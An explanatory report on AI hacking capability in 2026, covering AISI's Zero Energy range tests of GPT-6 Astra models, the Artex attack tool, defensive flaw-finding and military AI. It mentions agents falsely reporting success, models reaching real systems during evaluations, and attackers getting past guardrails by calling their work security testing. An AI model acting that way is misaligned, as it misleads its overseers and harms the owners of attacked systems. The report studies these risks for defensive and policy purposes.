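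The largest difference from The Last Ones is that nobody planted a way into the new range. The designers of the earlier range had planted a chain of flaws, so they knew that a solution existed. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the new range as a test of whether a model could find its own path through a network that security specialists had reviewed. The models started with a connection to the network but no login. Their only objective was administrator control of the research zone's Windows machines, and they had no hints about how to achieve it.

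On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's two newest flagship models had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, after an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, never solved the range.

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168 per solution, or roughly $11 an hour. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These times can't be plotted on the horizon curve, which measures hours of human work.

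The consistency is more informative than the record time. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, at the 95% confidence level, that the model would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. In April, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on a far easier network, a rate that would interest an attacker who can tolerate repeated failure. The newer rate is high enough that an attacker could plan on succeeding.

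Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Both models also behaved in ways AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired tools when the existing ones failed. Even with early access to the models, AISI misjudged the frontier within the five months it needed to build the test. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that AISI admitted that, at this rate, models may beat new ranges before anyone has finished building them.

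### Weighing the caveats

AISI switched off the models' hacking safeguards for the test. These safeguards limit who can use the capability today but hardly affect whether it exists. GPT-6 Astra will usually refuse a member of the public who asks for help with an attack. OpenAI reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in tests where people try to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve of these requests still gets through, though OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky and restricts them further. None of these obstacles applies to OpenAI itself, nor would they apply to a government with unrestricted access or to someone who stole the model's weights. The NCSC expects open-weight models of comparable ability to appear during 2027.

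The lack of defenders is the most serious limitation. Zero Energy ran automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI watched for alerts, cut off a suspicious computer or reset a stolen password. A competent security team could do a lot in 15 hours. Some evidence also suggests that AI models have improved less at staying hidden than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that the model succeeded on every simulated network attack in one set of short exercises, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On exercises in evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though the newer model solved Zero Energy every time and the older one never did.

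A network configuration mistake also helped the models. AISI had meant them to break into an outward-facing machine before they could reach anything internal, but the mistake let them skip this step. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's acknowledgement that the models "unintentionally started the evaluation from a position of assumed compromise". The result therefore doesn't show that they would have got in from outside. But they had no login or internet connection, and The Last Ones also gives the attacker access at the start, so the comparison with April still holds. Many real attackers reach the same position more easily, for example by stealing a password or getting an employee to open a malicious attachment.

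AISI asked the models to gain administrator control, which is close to what most intruders want, but not to steal large amounts of data unnoticed, keep their access for months or stop the company from operating. Some features of the network made the attack easier. According to Help Net Security, AISI had to turn off a set of Windows protections that worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Other features made it harder, since the network had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old machines that real companies accumulate. It also used no cloud services, which removed some defences and some openings. The NCSC's Peter Haigh, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened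 organisation. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in its announcement, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This is partly because it did not push the models as hard as it could have. A larger budget, better software for running the agent, or a person steering it might all improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker. The unfamiliar experimental behaviour also made the institute suspect abilities that its range could not reveal. GPT-5.6 Sol might likewise have succeeded with more time or computing power.

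These are good reasons to think the models can do more to a network like Zero Energy than the test recorded. But the misconfiguration and the lack of defenders still made the network easier to attack than a real one. The test doesn't establish a minimum for what the models can do to a closely monitored network that they must enter from outside.

This may not reassure ordinary organisations, because many have no skilled team watching around the clock. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could by themselves compromise some share of British company networks, given the security practices the NCSC usually sees. He was judging from experience, and no one has measured the share.

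### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI sorts its models by risk under a policy it calls the Preparedness Framework, and the highest level for hacking is "Critical". As OpenAI defines it, a model can reach this level in either of two ways:

- It finds and builds working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity, in many hardened, real-world critical systems, with no human help.
- It invents and carries out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

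OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below "Critical". In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it could not rule out the Critical level for that model. It rated the model Critical at launch, the first time it had applied that threshold, and later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating. According to Constantin, AISI said its results support both ratings.

Zero Energy fits the second criterion quite well, since the models had a general goal and devised their own strategies against a hardened network. The evidence for the first criterion is weaker. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a technology company's blog, notes that it scored only 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The rebuilt version is probably the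 better guide, since those flaws are less likely to have been in the model's training data, though 39% is still a formidable score.

Irregular appears to disagree. It judged that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on "fully hardened targets". Part of the difference must come from the word "hardened", which has no agreed measure. AISI's network followed many recommended practices, but it had a misconfigured setting, some protections were turned off and nobody was monitoring it. If a hardened target must include active defenders, the Critical rating is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence hasn't yet fully confirmed it.

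The rating also covers only capability, not safeguards. OpenAI released both models to the public after giving them this rating, reasoning that its safeguards would contain the risk. The company has a commercial interest in how it judges both capability and safeguards, so AISI's agreement about capability is useful.

### Threats to encryption

Range tests concern flaws in particular networks, but AI could also do harm by weakening the cryptography that protects data everywhere. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency called discoveries by frontier AI companies, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information.

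One such system is RSA, a method for encrypting messages and signing them so that a recipient can check who sent them. Each user publishes a very large number that is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who could work out the primes could read the user's messages and forge the user's signature, so RSA is secure only if factoring the number is too slow to attempt. The published number in a 1024-bit key has about 309 decimal digits, and cryptographers consider keys of this length within reach of a well-funded attacker. American federal standards have ruled them out for new signatures since 2014, and the usual replacement has 2,048 bits or more.

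A faster attack that worked only on the short keys would mostly threaten equipment and software that nobody has updated. If AI found a practical way to break the longer keys now in use, that would matter more than any result on a cyber range. The maintainers of a program can fix an ordinary flaw in it with an update, but a weakness in an encryption method affects everything that relies on it, and repairing that means replacing keys, and sometimes devices, one owner at a time.

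### A test of defended networks

The tests do not show whether a current model can break into a network that competent people are defending. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that assessments now probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with monitoring and real-time response. It also intends to tighten the isolation of Zero Energy and to run the next version from starting positions both outside and inside the network. It expects to test models from other companies as well.

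A decisive test would start the model outside an up-to-date network with every protection switched on, and give it a goal that takes time to achieve, such as removing a large set of files. A security team of ordinary professional skill would defend the network without knowing when the attack was due, and could shut down machines and lock accounts. Testers would repeat the exercise with weaker and stronger teams, with teams helped by an equally capable model, and with expert human attackers in the model's place. The comparison with human attackers is needed because skilled people already get into some defended networks, so a few successes by a model would show little that is new.

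If the model reached its goal in most runs against an ordinary team, anyone who had such a model without safeguards would be able to break into defended networks. If it succeeded only against weak or absent teams, the danger would be mostly to organisations that can't afford good ones. If the result depended on whether the defenders had the model too, access to frontier models would become the main issue in defence. Testers would also have to let the model try many times, because attacks cost $168 each and a defence that stops nine attempts in ten may not stop an attacker who can afford a hundred.

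## AI hacking in real attacks and in defence

Unlike the controlled tests, real attacks target networks that people are trying to defend, but they are much harder to measure. Victims often keep quiet, failed attempts attract little notice, and investigators can't always tell an AI agent's work from a person's. Within those limits, the record up to early December 2026 shows a fast rise in attacks by people using AI agents, mostly on weaknesses that security staff have known about for years.

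### From one campaign to a common tool

Claude did most of the work in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, though the hackers had to check its results. In *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*, AI Risk Explorer considered the model particularly useful for collecting passwords and keys, extracting sensitive data and turning it into intelligence reports.

Anthropic banned the hackers' accounts, alerted the authorities and widened its monitoring, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a memo by the law firm Paul Weiss. Anthropic could ban the accounts only because the hackers were using a model on its own servers.

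A year later, attackers depended much less on any one company. Artex, an open-source program written for security testers, breaks the user's instructions into tasks for a group of AI agents, which scan the target, look for a way in and copy out data. It has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes an FBI alert which found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models. These were cheap and reasonably capable, and showed no visible guardrails when the user described the work as security testing. The developer withdrew Artex from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial edition stayed in circulation.

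The FBI issued that alert on 13 November. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026), attackers had used Artex since at least August, and some gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people. Amazon's decoy machines recorded Artex agents searching for the keys that customers use to pay for commercial AI models. The attackers used the stolen keys to pay for further searches.

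Reports of these attacks often count attempts as successes. The Vanguard USA wrote that attackers who compromised a ConnectWise backup product gained access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but IBTimes UK reports that this figure counts attempted sign-ins. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, about 7% of that figure. Accounts of Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, differ even more. iAfrica, citing the security firm CrowdStrike, reports over 200 targets and at least nine compromises, while The Vanguard USA reports about 140 breaches in 11 days. The lower counts are safer to rely on, though they are minimums.

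On 22 June, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in a rare joint statement that advanced AI would probably increase cyber risk over the coming months (Mishcon de Reya, *Five Eyes on AIs*, 2026). Three months later, no comparable rise in attacks had appeared, according to Martin (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). But on 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). It attributed this largely to tools like Artex combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. That phrase does not quantify the rise, and publicity about Artex may have helped some victims recognise attacks they would otherwise have missed.

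On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI tools since at least October to carry out various stages of intrusions with limited human involvement. Their targets included critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* links the warning to recent intrusions at three agencies. Hackers got into an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and systems at the Agriculture Department. Officials increasingly suspect hackers affiliated with China who used Artex, but the agencies have not confirmed this and China denies it. If the suspicion is right, these are among the best examples so far of AI agents helping attackers get into organisations with professional security staff. However, the full extent of the intrusions is unclear,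 and the CIA presumably protects its unclassified systems less heavily than its secret ones.

### Old weaknesses at a lower price

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which announced the rise, reports that none of the weaknesses under attack was new and that the agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* adds that attackers were mostly using default or leaked passwords, badly configured cloud systems and poorly protected interfaces between programs, rather than known software flaws. AI developers had seen much the same by accident over the summer, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

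The NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026 are consistent with this, although most of that year came before Artex. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks and gave support in 337 cases, of which 80 were nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with an attack on an internet-facing application, a deceptive message, the misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service.

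AI has therefore mainly reduced the work an attack takes. A forgotten supplier portal with a default password was always easy to break into, but somebody had to spend an afternoon finding it, and most organisations weren't worth that much effort to attackers. Brundage and colleagues expected roughly this change in 2018.

The NCSC expects this pattern to continue. It published its assessment to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), with its annual review in November. According to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, the agency thinks Britain will probably face AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, and that attackers are more likely to use AI to scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. Old industrial equipment is a particular worry because much of it was never meant to connect to the internet. The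 NCSC has a fairly good record on such forecasts. In May 2025 it said AI would almost certainly keep making intrusions more effective and so more frequent.

The judgement about new vulnerabilities looks less reliable. The week before the review appeared, governments and companies were rushing to install updates because researchers using AI had found two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. Either flaw could in theory let an outsider take over a web server without a password. Attackers probably rarely use such discoveries because old weaknesses still work and cheap models can find them. If organisations fixed those weaknesses, the better-equipped attackers would have a reason to turn to new flaws, which the best models can find. The autumn's attacks are therefore good evidence of what attackers need at present, but much weaker evidence of what they could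 do.

### Finding flaws for the defence

Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the spring of 2026. UK ministers, quoted in Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* (2026), called it "substantially more capable" at cyberattacks than earlier models. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include the main developers, argues that the model was roughly on trend. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a difficult software-engineering test would reach 87% a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. In 2024, an AI agent in a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, on its own. If Mythos Preview was on trend, other developers will soon have similar models, and defenders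 who got early access have limited time to use it.

Anthropic tried to use that time through Project Glasswing, which gave the model to chosen companies and maintainers. Its success depends on fixes, since a flaw that is found but not repaired is as dangerous as before. Maintainers have patched some of the flaws, and Martin reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer. This is consistent with the project working, though other models and human researchers must account for part of the increase. The number of patches issued also doesn't show how many users installed them.

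The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a trial in which staff from nine government organisations held weekly sessions using frontier models to search their departments' public code for weaknesses. In a month they found 407 and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per weakness, not counting staff time. Other controls already contained some of the weaknesses. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

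One serious weakness let an outsider take over part of the process for updating a government service. Anyone could comment on a proposed code change, and an automated workflow copied text from the comment into its own settings. A carefully written comment could therefore make the government's machine run the writer's commands. An attacker could then have stolen the workflow's access keys and perhaps altered the service's code. The usual checks on unknown contributors didn't help because they applied to proposed changes, and this workflow started from a comment.

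The teams got their best results by giving models narrow jobs in a fixed sequence. One team had separate agents sort, check, audit, trace and judge each finding, and a person then verified the remaining findings. The officials concluded that this structure mattered more than the choice of model, and that many models near the frontier scanned code about equally well. This helps defenders without access to the most restricted models. It must also help attackers without access, so keeping the best model private gives less protection.

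Agents also produced possible findings much faster than people could check them, and every real one still had to be fixed in the usual way. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, thinks this problem is inherent in defence. Martin reports that Chismon argued in September that an attacking agent gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit either works or it doesn't. A defending agent often gets no such signal, and it works on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can stop the business just as an attack can. So a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. The argument is convincing for urgent changes to running systems, but it applies less to searching code before release, where a mistaken finding only wastes time.

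The US National Security Agency (NSA) has continued to test versions of Mythos despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relies on reporting by The New York Times. The agency uses them defensively, to test American military networks, and offensively, to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A recently departed senior official compared giving up Mythos altogether to "unilateral disarmament". This shows how highly officials rate the model, but tests of whether it could break into highly protected foreign networks were still under way.

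An agency responsible for both cyber attack and defence often has to choose between the two jobs. Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a program that American and Chinese offices both use. If it tells the maker, both countries can install the fix, and the NSA loses a way into Chinese systems. If it keeps quiet, American offices stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The more flaws AI finds, the more often the agency faces this choice.

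### A model of flaws and fixes

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), the AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in some contests, including the search for software flaws, attackers benefit at first when both sides put in more resources, but defenders benefit later as both sides keep adding more.

Suppose a body of software contains 1,000 flaws. The attacker finds a share q of them, and the defender independently finds the same share. The defender writes a fix for every flaw it finds, but a share u of the fixes go uninstalled. The attacker knows 1000q flaws. The defender has missed a share 1 − q of these, and has fixed another share uq on paper only. So the number the attacker can use is:

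usable flaws = 1000q[(1 − q) + uq]

Better AI raises q for both sides. Attackers can also study a published fix to learn what it repairs, and the last column of the table includes this effect. Every uninstalled fix then gives them a usable flaw, even if they had not found it themselves, so the formula becomes 1000q[(1 − q) + u].

| Share each side finds (q) | All fixes installed (u = 0) | 30% uninstalled (u = 0.3) | 30% uninstalled, and fixes reveal flaws |
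|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 93 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 325 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 333 | 360 |

When everyone installs every fix, the attacker does best if each side finds half of the flaws. If both find fewer, most of the flaws the attacker finds stay unfixed, but there are few of them. If both find more, the defender has usually found the same flaws. When 30% of fixes are not installed, the attacker's total of usable flaws rises as both sides find more, and then hardly falls.

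The first formula equals 1000[q − (1 − u)q²], which is largest when q = 1/[2(1 − u)]. With u = 0.3, the peak is 357 flaws at q = 0.71. If half or more of the fixes go uninstalled, better AI keeps adding to the attacker's stock until both sides have found every flaw. Once they have, 1000u flaws remain usable, which is fewer than the 90 or so at q = 0.1 only if u is below about 9%. The optimistic half of the argument therefore depends heavily on how well people install updates.

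The two sides may not find the same share of flaws. If u stays at 0.3 and the defender has a better model that finds 90% while the attacker finds 50%, the attacker has 185 usable flaws instead of 325. If the attacker finds 90% and the defender 50%, the attacker has 585. This difference is the best argument for giving defenders early access, though the benefit depends on how long they stay ahead.

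The independence assumption probably makes the outlook too pessimistic. Two sides with similar AI systems will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender if it finds them first. The model leaves out this timing. It also treats all flaws as equally useful and their stock as fixed, although programmers and their AI agents add new code every day. In practice, one good flaw may be enough for an attacker to get in, so cutting the total from 333 to 90 might not protect a particular company.

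The model's largest omission is weaknesses other than software flaws. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cites the telecoms company Verizon's finding that attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. The model barely covers the other 69%. Software patches can't fix leaked passwords or stop employees from believing convincing messages, and the NCSC found many such weaknesses in the autumn's attacks.

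The value of u also varies enormously. A web browser updates itself within days, while the controller in a water plant may run for decades, and its operator may be unable to patch it safely. Officials are trying to reduce u. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, and CyberScoop quotes a call for updating "all-of-the-time" instead of monthly or quarterly. For now, AI probably helps defenders most where software updates itself and attackers most where it doesn't, which includes a good deal of critical infrastructure.

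### Whether hacking can decide a conflict

Even a large advantage in breaking into networks may not win a war. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, review three decades of cyber operations and find that none was decisive by itself. Russian cyberattacks accompanied the invasion of Georgia in 2008, and American ones apparently cut the power in Caracas briefly as US forces entered Venezuela. In both cases the attacker was far stronger anyway, and soldiers decided the outcome. Cyberattacks worked poorly against a more equal opponent. Russia tried to cripple Ukraine's communications and energy networks at the start of the 2022 invasion, but the attacks were limited and Ukraine recovered quickly. Russian hackers then turned mostly to gathering intelligence for missile and drone strikes.

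Cyberattacks in the 2026 war with Iran have so far followed the same pattern. Combs (2026) reports in *FBI working with private sector and US allies* that Iran-backed attacks on the United States rose sharply after the American and Israeli strikes in February, and that hacks linked to Iran affected American water systems. David Liebenberg of the security firm Cisco Talos told Combs that even unsophisticated attacks that defenders quickly stop can have a big psychological effect. That effect can be useful to a government, but it falls far short of forcing an enemy to give in.

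The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer explains this record with a "subversive trilemma" between speed, intensity and control. A hacker works through somebody else's system and has to study it before turning it against its owner. Speed is how quickly the attacker can prepare and act, intensity is how much damage follows, and control is how far the attacker can keep hold of the system and get the intended effect. As Bahrami and colleagues summarise the argument, improving one tends to weaken the other two. An attacker in a hurry has to use whatever access is available, and the attack may do little damage or spread to the wrong machines. Causing a large blackout at a chosen hour takes months of quiet preparation, during which the defender may discover the intruder or replace the equipment.

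AI most clearly loosens the limit on speed. Artex users gained privileged access in under three hours, and agents can prepare many attacks at once, so a state would no longer have to choose a few targets years ahead. But getting in takes up only part of the preparation time, because someone still has to learn how a particular power station works and what would break it.

There is less evidence on intensity. AI agents could combine many small effects, and a model has reached simulated industrial machinery in tests, but this doesn't show that AI could cause severe physical damage outside a test. European governments blame Russia's security service for a failed attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off 500,000 people in winter. The attack is weak evidence about AI in particular, but it shows that even a capable state can fail at sabotage.

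Control has probably changed least, and AI may even make it worse. An agent that falsely reports a working password is a nuisance to a spy, but a commander who has timed an air raid around a blackout could lose aircraft if an agent falsely reports that the power is out. Amazon couldn't confirm what Artex agents claimed to have achieved on systems beyond its decoys, and the attackers may not have been able to either. Agents that adapt to unfamiliar systems could improve control by checking the effects of their actions and regaining lost access. Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to loosen all three limits, but they define control mainly as the ability to repeat an attack and use it as a deterrent, which is easier to automate than achieving a precise effect. Several of them work for companies that build or sell AI security tools.

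Cyber damage is usually temporary, because engineers can restart machines and restore data. Bahrami and colleagues suggest comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If attackers disable five electricity substations a day and crews restore three, the number out of action grows by two a day and reaches 20 after ten days, even though each outage is repairable. If crews can restore five or more a day, no backlog builds up. AI could raise the attackers' rate considerably, but to sustain it they would need fresh access every day against a country that had begun disconnecting equipment and running it by hand. Nobody has yet sustained such a campaign in a war.

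Ratcliffe's comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak because hacking makes a poor threat. A state can display a missile without making it less dangerous, but if it reveals which flaw it would use against a rival's power grid, the rival will fix the flaw. Unless AI can replace lost access as fast as defenders remove it, a state will gain more from hacking than from threatening to hack. At present, hacking looks like a strong aid to espionage, crime and conventional attack, but it is doubtful that it could win a war alone.

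### Evidence that would settle the balance

Better counts of ordinary attacks would help most. Insurers and the firms that clean up after break-ins could publish how many organisations AI agents attacked, how many they got into, and how long the defenders took to notice, with separate figures for well-run and neglected networks. If attempts multiplied but well-run networks were breached no more often than before, the attackers' advantage would come mainly from neglect, and spending on basic security would remove much of it. It would be much worse if a growing share of attacks succeeded against good security teams.

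To apply the model to software flaws, researchers would need to measure the share of machines still missing a fix after a week and after a year, how often attackers used a flaw before a fix existed, and the share of the flaws attackers used that defenders' own AI had already found. Quick installation of fixes and a large share of flaws already found would support the optimistic half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument. If attackers kept getting in through flaws that defenders had searched for and missed, restricting access to the best AI models would look more worthwhile.

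There would be strong evidence that cyberattacks are useful in war if a state repeatedly disabled important systems in a country of similar strength, at times that suited its forces, and faster than engineers could repair them. A single blackout would prove little. The NSA may already know partly whether such attacks are possible from its tests against protected foreign networks, but it has strong reasons to keep the results secret.

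## Military uses beyond hacking

Armed forces already use AI to search for targets and to steer drones over the last stretch of a flight. They also use language models for intelligence and planning, though most of what the public knows about particular operations comes from unnamed sources. Large swarms that choose their own targets, and models that run whole battles, are still plans or predictions. Nobody publishes tests of military systems that are comparable to AISI's cyber range tests, so the evidence is weaker than it is for hacking.

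### From sensor data to a strike

Suppose an army is hunting for mobile missile launchers in a region full of lorries. Drones, satellites and intercepted signals supply far more material than analysts can review. A computer-vision model marks each object in the images that resembles a launcher and gives it a confidence score. Other software combines radar images, phone signals and video frames that appear to come from the same vehicle into one record with a location. A ranking program then orders the records by criteria the commanders have set, such as how dangerous the launcher is, how long it will probably stay put and which aircraft can reach it. An officer reviews the top of the list, weighs the evidence, the law and the likely harm to civilians, and approves or rejects each strike.

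Errors can enter at every stage. A vision model trained on clear desert images may fail in snow or smoke, or mark a decoy as a target. The software that combines data can wrongly link a fighter's phone to a relative's car. A location can be out of date an hour after the sensor records it. The officer usually sees the evidence the software has selected, so an early mistake may seem to confirm the target.

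False alarms also matter more when real targets are rare. Suppose the images show 100,000 vehicles, of which 500 are launchers, and the model finds 90% of the launchers but wrongly marks 1% of the other vehicles. It marks 450 launchers and 995 harmless vehicles, so fewer than a third of the marked vehicles are launchers. If officers approve every real launcher and reject 90% of the false alarms, 18% of the approved targets are still wrong. If they are hurried and reject only half of the false alarms, just over half of the approved targets are wrong. Human review protects people only if the officers have time and some independent evidence.

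### Which uses are confirmed

The Pentagon's Maven programme, which began in 2017 to search drone video, is the best-documented case. The evidence that it saves labour is much stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. In February 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command told Bloomberg that Maven had helped to find targets for air strikes in the Middle East. Bloomberg put the number at more than 85 strikes on a single day. It also reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Researchers at Georgetown University found that the corps could run a targeting cell with about 20 people that compared well with one of some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

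Israel's military has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel to produce targets in Gaza faster. The evidence on a second system, Lavender, is disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. It also reported that the army knew that about 10% of these marks were wrong, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name. If those figures applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and one officer could have checked every name in about 206 hours. The military denied using AI to identify terrorists and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

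Claude's role in American operations has been reported but is less firmly established. The Wall Street Journal wrote in February 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the military had used Claude through the software company Palantir in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Anthropic declined to say whether Claude was involved in the raid. The Journal later reported that Central Command had used the model in the first strikes on Iran to make intelligence assessments, identify targets and simulate battles. In March, Central Command's chief confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sift data in the Iran war, but he did not name a product. He said people made the final decisions.

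### Drones in Ukraine and China

A pilot who flies an attack drone by video link often loses the picture in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone drops low or meets jamming. With onboard guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and a small vision model in the drone follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it. Gupta and Reddie (2026) report in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine is using such models at scale. These models have millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models, and run on a chip about 14 times less powerful than a high-end data-centre processor. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimated in 2025 that onboard guidance raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%.

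The most quoted figures from the war in Ukraine cover drones in general, including those a person flies by hand from launch to impact. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that Ukraine carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025 and hit 180,000 Russian targets in May 2026 alone. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. These figures show that cheap drones have changed the war, but they don't measure what AI has added, and some come from one of the warring sides.

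China, by contrast, can make enormous numbers of drones but has hardly used them in combat. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make between 8 and 15 million drones in 2026, and notes that some of their light shows have coordinated more than 30,000 at once. Drones in a light show follow planned routes and nobody jams or shoots at them, so the shows are better evidence of manufacturing and control software than of combat ability. China also has little battlefield data for training because it has not fought a war since 1979.

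Some Chinese research has a clear military purpose. Gupta and Reddie describe *Zhousidun*, an image dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to identify the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, into a tool for military intelligence. Neither case shows that Chinese forces have put a working system into service.

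### The "AI-first" memorandum

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The Department of War said seven projects would lead the effort, each with a single accountable leader and a first demonstration due within six months. One, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". Others cover swarms, simulations and access to leading AI models for all three million staff.

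The memorandum is most specific about speed. New models must reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. Officials will review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. These orders give little information about what the projects have achieved.

The same caution applies to the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. It is meant to supply autonomous and robotic systems to all the services. Kommersant's *Хегсет объявил о создании командования по развитию автономного оружия*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that the command should be fully working in October 2027.

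The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, has examined how carefully the Pentagon is building such systems. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the watchdog's October survey of officials on 10 of more than 300 projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Six of the 10 officials said their teams had found risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in service. The office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its 10 posts. Ten projects are a small sample and some were at an early stage, but the survey suggests that the Pentagon's ability to check these systems has not kept up with its orders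 to build them quickly.

### What the American rule requires of people

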